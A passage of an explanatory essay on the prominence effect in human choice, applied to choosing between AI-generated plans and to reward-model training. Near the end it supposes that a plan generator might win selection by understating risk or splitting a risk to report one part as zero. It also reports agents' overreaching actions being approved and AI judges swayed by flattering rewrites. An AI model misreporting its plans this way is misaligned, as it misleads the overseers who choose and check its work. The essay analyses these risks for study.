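| Television (rating) | Picture quality | One clearly better, one clearly worse | 69% | 47% |
| Apartment (rating) | General condition | One clearly better, one clearly worse | 66% | 42% |
| Car (choice) | Fuel efficiency | One better but discontinued, one clearly worse | 82% | 69% |
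| Disaster to support (choice) | Number of survivors affected | One clearly worse | 75% | 58% |

Separate groups had said which attribute was more important, although only 60% of 48 people named picture quality.

Some of these drops exaggerate the change. When people rate four televisions on a six-point scale, the best and worst take up the ends, so the other two are more likely to tie, and ties rose from 11% to 23%. In the car experiment, 8% of people shown the larger set bought nothing. Among those who bought one of the original cars, the share who chose the more efficient one fell only from 82% to about 76%. The disaster experiment is more convincing, because the same calculation gives a fall from about 80% to 66%.

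In another car experiment, with 176 people, the extra options did not change how important people said fuel efficiency was compared with ride quality. The difference averaged 2.06 points on a ten-point scale with two cars and 2.04 with four. But these ratings explained 53% of the variation in people's preferences with two cars and only 12% with four. People seem to have kept the same view of what mattered but relied on it less in forming their preferences, although the compressed rating scale probably accounts for part of the fall.

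Directing people's attention to the prominent attribute restored its influence. With restaurants that differed in distance and quality, the share of people who favoured the better restaurant dropped from 87% when they saw two options to 69% when they saw four. When Evangelidis and Levav also described a former favourite that was better than any of the options, so that every option meant a loss of quality, the share was 85% with two options and 91% with four. In a follow-up experiment with cars, asking people which attribute was more important before they rated the options also removed the drop.

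A middle option can have a similar effect. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson offered people a 500-gigabyte hard drive for $57.89 and a 750-gigabyte one for $61.99. Most people considered capacity more important than price, and 94% chose the larger drive. When a 320-gigabyte drive was added for $49.98, only 65% chose the 750-gigabyte drive. The share choosing the 500-gigabyte drive, now the middle option, rose from 6% to 21%. People with stable preferences might switch to the new drive, but they would have no reason to switch from 750 gigabytes to 500.

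A recent model shows how extra options could reverse a choice even if the importance of each attribute stays fixed. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a choice depends on how the options rank on each attribute and how much attention each attribute gets. Here is a simplified version with two cars, in which fuel efficiency gets 60% of the attention, ride quality gets 40%, and the lowest average rank wins:

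1. The efficient car ranks first on efficiency and second on ride, for an average of 1.4. The comfortable car averages 1.6, so the efficient car wins.
2. A third car then arrives that is worse than the comfortable one on both attributes but rides better than the efficient one.
3. The efficient car drops to third on ride, and its average becomes 1.8. The comfortable car still averages 1.6, so it now wins.

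This can explain why adding a lopsided set of options changes choices, but it can't easily explain the television result, because the two extra televisions affect the ranks of the original pair equally.

Changing an existing option can also shift how much weight people give each attribute. In *Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making*, Arad and Maltz (2021) asked 201 people whether their employer should pay a bonus into their current account, a savings plan that paid 4% interest, or a risky share. When the current account paid no interest, 23% chose it. When it paid 2%, only 11% did, and most of the difference went to the savings plan. An interest rate of 0.1% had a similar effect. When the savings plan was not offered, paying interest on the current account made no difference, so people did not dislike the interest itself. Arad and Maltz think the interest drew attention to safe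 gains, on which the savings plan was best, and away from easy access to the money.

In a second experiment, 393 people ranked three ways of paying themselves and a stranger. They received 100 shekels under every option, while the stranger received 140 under one and 160 under another. When the stranger received 130 under the third option, only 18% ranked 140 above 160. When the stranger also received 100, the share rose to 32%, presumably because an equal split made people think about inequality. A payment of 110 to the stranger did not have this effect.

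Arad and Maltz use "prominence" to mean how much attention a feature attracts, which may differ from how important people say it is. Neither they nor Evangelidis used a matching task, so their experiments don't show how much extra options narrow the gap between choice and matching. The experiments do weaken the case for treating choice as the true measure of people's values, because a person's values presumably don't change when a shop discontinues a car.

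### Three decision aids on one example

Asking people how strongly they prefer an option does little to narrow the gap, since Fischer and Hawkins found that such answers resemble choices. Decision analysts instead try to make people work out their trade-offs before they decide. Suppose that a city is comparing two road safety programmes, with these invented figures:

| Programme | Deaths prevented | Cost | Months of road closures |
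|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | £50 million | 12 |
| B | 30 | £30 million | 4 |

**Cost per life saved.** Programme A prevents 10 more deaths than B for an extra £20 million, or £2 million per additional death prevented. If road closures don't matter, an official who would pay up to £4 million to prevent a death should choose A, and one who would pay only up to £1 million should choose B. The comparison has to use the extra cost and the extra deaths prevented, because the average costs per death prevented, £1.25 million for A and £1 million for B, don't show that preventing each of the 10 additional deaths costs £2 million.

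This calculation shows the official the cost per life saved, but the official still has to set a limit on it. Setting that limit is much like answering a matching question, so it may be too low for the same reasons. Showing the cost could also draw extra attention to it, just as a small interest rate drew attention to safe gains. There seems to be no published test of whether showing people the cost per life saved brings their choices closer to their matching answers.

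**Swing weights.** The official imagines a programme with the worst figure in every column: 30 deaths prevented, a cost of £50 million and 12 months of closures. They choose the figure they would most like to improve to the best level in the table, and give that improvement 100 points. Suppose they choose preventing 10 more deaths, then give 50 points to saving £20 million and 25 to avoiding eight months of closures. A offers the first improvement and scores 100. B offers the other two and scores 75, so A wins. These points imply that preventing a death is worth £4 million.

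The method ties importance to the actual differences, so answering that "lives matter more than money" is no longer enough. But its opening question, which figure to improve first, is close to the original choice. If the programmes differed only in deaths and cost, the two would be the same, and the prominent attribute could win for the same reason as before. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* found the prominence effect in some methods from decision analysis.

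Tests with known weights suggest the opposite. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes earlier research in which swing weights were too low for the more important attributes and too high for the less important ones. The MBA students, who also had known values to reproduce, similarly weighted the main attributes too equally in their choices. These results don't show what happens when officials have to form their own values.

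**Even swaps.** In this method, which Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa introduced in *Even swaps*, the official changes one programme on paper until the two differ in only one respect:

1. The official shortens A's closures from 12 months to 4 and decides that this is worth £10 million. A's cost rises to £60 million, and closures drop out of the comparison.
2. They then reduce the deaths A prevents from 40 to 30. They decide that these 10 lives are worth £40 million, so A's cost falls to £20 million.
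3. The programmes now differ only in cost. A costs £20 million and B costs £30 million, so A is better.

Each swap is a matching task. If the official had valued the 10 lives at £20 million, A would have ended up at £40 million and B would have been the better option.

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that different sequences of swaps systematically lead to different choices. They traced this to scale compatibility and loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The example shows how scale compatibility could have this effect. Suppose people overweight whichever attribute they adjust to offset a change in another, so they adjust it only half as much as they should. If the official always makes the swaps in money, they are worth £5 million and £20 million, and A ends up at £35 million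 and loses. If the official makes them in lives instead, A prevents 1.25 fewer deaths in exchange for the shorter closures and 2.5 fewer for the lower cost. It still prevents 36.25 deaths, against 30 for B, and wins.

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suggest procedures that let such errors cancel out. *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs* (2002), an experiment on medical decisions, found that the size of both biases varies from one trade-off to another, which would make a standard correction difficult.

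Sun and colleagues tested a similar remedy on 336 people who were choosing an apartment. In the standard trade-off procedure, people match options by adjusting one reference attribute against each of the others. The weights depended on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute, and using both as references reduced this bias. But the weights described people's own preferences, so there was no right answer to check them against, and the remedy may have made them more coherent without making them more accurate.

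Researchers have also tested these aids mostly one step at a time. *System debiasing*, a presentation from Aalto University, argues that they should evaluate the whole process, since errors at separate steps can build up or cancel out. It adds that such tests are cumbersome even with students and impossible with real decision makers. There is also little evidence on less formal aids, such as the steps Delaney and Slovic propose for national security lawyers.

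## Which features of AI plans would people overweight?

Decision aids are designed for choosing among existing options. AI systems can now write the options too, so people are left to choose between complete descriptions. In this kind of task, people give more weight to the prominent attribute.

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposes an arrangement of this kind, called an open agency. For large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, people give several AI models a goal, and the models propose different plans. Other models criticise the plans and advise on the choice. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while people and other systems monitor the results. Drexler prefers this to giving the whole job to a single agent, which might not disclose its plans. He points out that the same pattern already works for small jobs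 such as travel planning, where an AI system suggests alternatives and then makes the reservations.

People discard most of the proposed plans, so the result depends heavily on how they choose. If the prominence effect carries over to AI plans, people will sometimes discard the plan that is better by their own stated trade-offs, even when every description is accurate.

### Studies of people and AI plans

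Nobody seems to have tested for the prominence effect in choices between AI plans, so any claim about which features people would overweight is a prediction. In the closest study, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people solved 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans from language models. Each question came with two plans. People said which one they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random.

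The plan most people picked was the more helpful one for only 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had picked as with the other one. In one maths problem, everyone rejected a correct plan with an unnecessary last step and picked a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer.

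People tended to pick shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. The preference for shorter plans was partly sound, since they did help with trivia. This is a different problem from prominence because people couldn't see how helpful a plan would be and had to guess from what they could see. In a test of prominence, people know the values of both attributes, and the weight they give each one changes. Balepur and colleagues also didn't include a matching task.

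In other studies, people didn't choose between finished plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants edited a single plan and then approved or changed each action. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants repaired a plan that could contain errors. The 131 participants in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) selected the goals a plan should meet, but the researchers had already assigned a value to each goal.

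People often approve an agent's actions one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on the permission system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses several reasons for poor approvals, including that people stop paying attention after many requests, accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, and agree more readily with a decision they see before forming their own. All three could also affect choices between plans, and none depends on which attribute people consider most important.

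### Two plans for a water company

Suppose that a water company wants to replace the software that controls its pumps. An accident during the work would cut off part of a town for a day. AI systems propose two plans:

| Plan | Risk of an accident | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 16 weeks |
| Y | 3% | 4 weeks |

The manager in charge considers safety more important than speed.

1. In a matching task, the manager says that Plan X would be as good as Plan Y if it took 12 weeks. X would then take 8 weeks longer and have a risk 2 percentage points lower, so one point is worth 4 weeks.
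2. X actually takes 16 weeks, which is 4 weeks too long. By this answer, Y is the better plan.
3. Suppose that θ is 0.5, so time counts half as much in choice as in matching. One point is then worth 8 weeks when the manager chooses.
4. The 2 points are now worth 16 weeks, and X takes only 12 weeks longer than Y. The manager picks X.

By the exchange rate in the matching answer, this choice wastes 4 weeks. The manager would keep choosing X until it took more than 20 weeks, so the choice could waste up to 8 weeks.

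The reversal depends on the size of the effect. Plan X takes 6 extra weeks for each extra point, so a manager with a matching rate of 4 switches to X only if θ is below two-thirds. If θ were 0.86, the weakest effect in the 1988 experiments, the manager would value a point at about 4.7 weeks and still pick Y. If θ were 0.19, the strongest effect, the manager would value a point at about 21 weeks and pick X even if it took 46 weeks.

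### Who would treat which feature as prominent?

Prominence depends on the other attribute in the comparison as well as on the person. Speed may be secondary when the alternative is safer, but prominent when the alternative is merely cheaper. The entries in this table are guesses based on what each person would find important and easy to defend:

| Feature | Probably prominent for | Probably secondary for |
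|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm | Safety reviewers and most of the public | Managers with a deadline |
| Cost | People who answer for a budget | People who spend someone else's |
| Speed | Managers with a deadline | Safety reviewers |
| Reversibility | People who must approve an untried method | Teams that have done the job many times |
| Human oversight | Patients, and professionals who would take the blame | People who would have to do the checking |
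| Privacy | Data protection officers, and people whose own records are at stake | Engineers who handle no personal data |

**Risk of harm** is the feature the public would be most likely to overweight. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals aimed at innovation. Some pairs had the same aim, so this implies that people picked safety about 60% of the time when it competed with innovation. The 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company rules, or between international and national ones.

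The same people also rated every proposal, and their ratings closely matched their choices. This match isn't evidence against the prominence effect, because people have often favoured the prominent attribute as much in ratings as in choice, and here they rated each pair right after choosing from it. The survey shows that safety is important to people, but it can't show that they overweight it because it had no matching task.

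A safety reviewer has more reason than most to overweight risk, because people will blame the reviewer for an accident but probably not for a delay. For a manager with a deadline, the fast plan may be the easiest to defend. The prediction is that speed will count for more when the manager chooses between plans than when the manager fills in a missing number, so a manager who values speed just as highly in both tasks doesn't show a prominence effect. Repeated approvals may not show a real preference either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may reflect fatigue and the need to keep moving. The evidence on roles is limited, since imagining a treasury job in the British COVID-19 experiment weakened the effect but didn't reverse it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job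 favoured safety less strongly than people with none of these. The public's priorities are therefore a poor guide to those of the people who will pick plans at work.

**Human oversight** is a strong candidate, judging by choice experiments on medical AI. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Australian women chose between screening programmes. In the statistical model of their choices, using AI alone instead of two human readers who can both see the AI's results carries a penalty of 1.153, while each additional 1% of radiologists that the AI outperforms adds a bonus of 0.022. The AI would therefore have to outperform another 52% of radiologists (1.153 ÷ 0.022) to make up for the loss of both human readers.

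A test of prominence therefore needs a matching task as well as a choice experiment. Suppose that the AI in the programme with two readers outperforms 40% of radiologists. The choices imply that an AI working alone would have to outperform about 92% for the two programmes to be equally attractive. If women asked to fill in that number wrote 66% on average, oversight would be worth half as much in matching as in choice (26 percentage points rather than about 52), and θ would be 0.5.

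In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 596 people in Singapore chose between uses of AI in health care. Their choices depended most on who takes responsibility for the decision (31.5% of the total influence), followed by whether the AI can explain itself (27.7%). Such percentages depend on the range of options researchers offer for each attribute. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found a similar preference in everyday life and work, where people often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision.

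Oversight is also easy to defend, since "a person will check it" sounds responsible even if the checking is poor. But if people approve around half of the overreaching actions they see, a plan with more approval steps may be slower without being much safer. Someone who picks that plan for its oversight could end up with less safety than they would want, given how they trade safety off against other things.

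Descriptions of plans usually express **reversibility** in words, such as "can be undone", while cost and time come in numbers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), oversight of agents now includes reviews of plans before execution and flags on irreversible actions. A flag may draw attention to reversibility without showing how much it is worth.

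The value of reversibility depends on how likely people are to need it. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of going wrong, and being able to undo it would then save 20 weeks. Reversibility is worth one week on average, plus something extra for people who dislike risk. Someone who accepts a four-week delay to get it may be giving up far too much time. A matching task would make them state how much delay reversibility is worth, but in a choice they can take the reversible plan without working that out.

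**Privacy.** The evidence is mixed. Privacy had no significant effect on the Australian women's choices. *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, a choice experiment with 533 Australians, found that concern about privacy varied from person to person. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that people bid too much for privacy disclosure labels, and concluded that uncertainty about leaks puts people off personalised AI, beyond any dislike of the leaks themselves. This overbidding is not evidence of the prominence effect, because bidding is a pricing task and the effect would make privacy count for less in pricing than in choice.

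**Cost and speed** will probably count for less in choice when the other attribute is a risk to people. People still value both, since the Australian women preferred shorter waits for results and participants in the radiotherapy study were willing to pay to save time. The setting also matters. In three experiments with 841 people, Gabi Schaap found that people weighed control over a decision against its benefits differently in financial and romantic contexts.

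Any of these predictions could fail if a plan eliminates one of the risks, since people are drawn to options that offer a possibility of no deaths. Suppose one plan has no risk of leaking customer records and a 4% risk of an accident, and another has a 1% risk of a leak and a 2% risk of an accident. The second plan is better for someone who considers the two harms equally bad, because its risks add up to 3 points instead of 4. But only the first can be described as having "no risk of a leak", and people may give that description more weight than the second plan's larger reduction in the risk of an accident.

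### Plans written to be picked

A person who picks one wrong plan loses a few weeks. The problem grows if the AI systems that write the plans learn from such choices.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a common version in which the scores predict the outcomes of comparisons:

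chance that A is picked over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If the people making the comparisons choose as though a point of risk were worth 8 weeks, the scores that best predict their choices will reflect that exchange rate. A plan generator rewarded for high scores will then apply the same rate in new plans.

Suppose that these are the fastest possible plans for the pumps at five levels of risk. The last two columns convert each plan's risk into weeks and add the time it takes, so lower totals are better:

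| Risk of an accident | Time needed | Total at 4 weeks per point (matching) | Total at 8 weeks per point (choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 week | 17 | 33 |
| 3% (Plan Y) | 4 weeks | **16** | 28 |
| 2% | 9 weeks | 17 | 25 |
| 1% (Plan X) | 16 weeks | 20 | **24** |
| 0.5% | 22 weeks | 24 | 26 |

The generator should write Plan Y, according to people's matching answers. But when people choose between plans, they pick the 2% plan over Y and Plan X over the 2% plan, so the generator moves towards X. It stops there because people pick X over the 0.5% plan.

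After enough training, AI systems may propose only plans that resemble X. The bias would then be harder to correct, because even a manager who carefully works out the trade-off can't pick Y if no system proposes it.

Managers with a deadline could cause the opposite drift. If speed is the prominent attribute and θ is again 0.5, someone with a matching rate of 4 weeks per point will choose at a rate of 2 weeks per point. The 4% plan then has the lowest total, 9 weeks against 10 for Plan Y, and the generator learns to propose more dangerous plans than the managers' own trade-offs justify.

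The drift stops only if people still give the secondary attribute some weight. If most people look only at the risk, the 0.5% plan beats X, a 0.4% plan beats that one however long it takes, and so on. Either kind of chooser could have produced the results of the traffic problem, but the two would affect a plan generator very differently.

A generator can also get its plan chosen by changing only the description. It might give a lower estimate of the risk, or split one risk into several so it can report one of them as zero. Training on people's choices would reward this as much as a real improvement, unless someone checks the figures. Drexler regards badly explained plans as good candidates for rejection, which is sensible, but rejecting them also favors plans that are easy to justify.

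There is some evidence that reward models favour the plans people pick over the plans that help them. Balepur and colleagues tested six of these models on their pairs of plans. For trivia, all six predicted which plan people would pick (60% to 66% correct) better than which plan would help them (51% to 53%). For maths, only two of the six did.

Bansal and colleagues showed that the form of the feedback can affect the final answers. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time without any selection. When people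 rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model's picks did very slightly better. Each reward model's picks therefore did better than the other's when people judged them with the kind of feedback it was trained on, but the experiment doesn't show that a prominent attribute was responsible.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that an AI agent predicts people's choices between lotteries better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. That makes choices attractive as training data. But if people overweight an attribute when they choose, an agent that predicts those choices perfectly will overweight it too.

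### Comparisons and scores in AI feedback

Training language models has produced many ratings and comparisons of the same answers, which seem a natural place to look for a prominence effect. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people's ratings and comparisons agreed in only about 41% of 500 cases. Most disagreements involved ties. In 45% of cases, people rated two answers equally but preferred one in the comparison, or rated them differently but called the comparison a tie. The ratings and the comparison favoured different answers in only 14% of cases.

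Noise could explain much of this. When several people compared the same two answers, one person's verdict matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. *Compare without Despair* (2024) also found that comparisons become arbitrary when two models' answers are hard to tell apart.

One result looks more like prominence. According to the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. If accuracy is the prominent attribute, it gained weight in choice. But an example in the paper shows the opposite, where people preferred the denser answer in the comparison but rated it lower because of its density. Ratings are also a poor substitute for matching, because they can show a prominence effect too.

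AI judges show a clearer difference between comparing answers and scoring them, but it isn't prominence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. In another test, the judges were told to consider only whether an answer followed formatting rules. When two answers followed them equally well, at least 85% of the scores were tied, but the judges declared a tie in no more than 7% of comparisons and usually favoured the rewritten answer. Comparing the answers gave more weight to an irrelevant feature, whereas prominence would have given more weight to following the formatting rules.

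*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing answers can work better or worse than scoring them separately, depending on the answers. On 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked better, GPT-3.5 was right 52% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 36% when it compared them. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. With ordinary answers, GPT-4o agreed with people's judgments more often when it compared (69%) than when it scored (52%). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research that found separate scoring more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge. These are old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

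Jeong and colleagues also read 100 of the explanations that AI judges gave for wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly named the flaw in the worse answer but still picked that answer. Similarly, a person might note that Plan X takes 12 weeks longer and still pick it because it is safer. But the person would be choosing based on the most important attribute, while the AI judges chose based on superficial appeal.

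Near-ties will be a particular problem if AI systems help to select plans. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented models with the same two options in both orders. The order never determined the choice when one option was better in every respect, but it determined 14% of choices that involved a trade-off and 42% of choices between options of equal value.

Choice experiments on AI can't show on their own which features people overweight, however large they are. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes them as more reliable than other ways of asking people what they want, because they resemble real decisions. That resemblance helps predict what people will pick, but not whether they would state the same trade-offs in a matching task.

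### A test with the same plans

The simplest test would have one group choose between two AI plans and another group match them. Plans X and Y need a small change first. Anyone who values a point of risk at less than 4 weeks would have to give X a negative risk to make it as good as Y, and anyone who values it at more than 8 weeks would have to give Y a negative duration. Adding 4 points of risk and 16 weeks to both plans mostly solves this and keeps both risks away from zero. X then has a 5% risk and takes 32 weeks, and Y has a 7% risk and takes 20 weeks.

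A separate group should first say which attribute is more important. The choice group then picks a plan, in random order, since even people can favour whatever comes first. (In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the first proposal won 56% of the time.) The matching group splits into four, each with a different number missing:

| Missing number | Actual figure | Answer at 4 weeks per point | Answers that favour X |
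|---|---|---|---|
| Time for X | 32 weeks | 28 weeks | Above 32 weeks |
| Time for Y | 20 weeks | 24 weeks | Below 20 weeks |
| Risk of X | 5% | 4% | Above 5% |
| Risk of Y | 7% | 8% | Below 7% |

If safety is prominent, people should favor X more often when choosing than when matching, whichever number they have to fill in. If the gap appears only when they fill in a time, scale compatibility or anchoring is the better explanation. If people favor X no more often when choosing than when matching, the prediction is wrong for these plans.

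The most convincing result would be that most people choose X while most matching answers favour Y, because random error is less likely to produce that pattern. If the true shares favouring X are 60% in choice and 40% in matching, about 260 people in each of the two main groups would give researchers an 80% chance of showing that both shares differ from half. Researchers could also ask the matching group to choose a few weeks later, which would show whether the same person's preference reverses.

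To test the prediction about roles, researchers could also recruit real safety reviewers and project managers with deadlines. If the easily defended attribute is the prominent one, X should gain in choice among the reviewers and Y among the managers. To test the prediction about drift, researchers could show some people a version in which X takes 56 weeks, or 18 weeks per point. With θ at 0.5, only people whose matching rate is above 9 would still pick X. If X's share barely falls, most of those who pick it are ignoring time altogether, and training a generator on their choices would do little to limit the delays in its plans.
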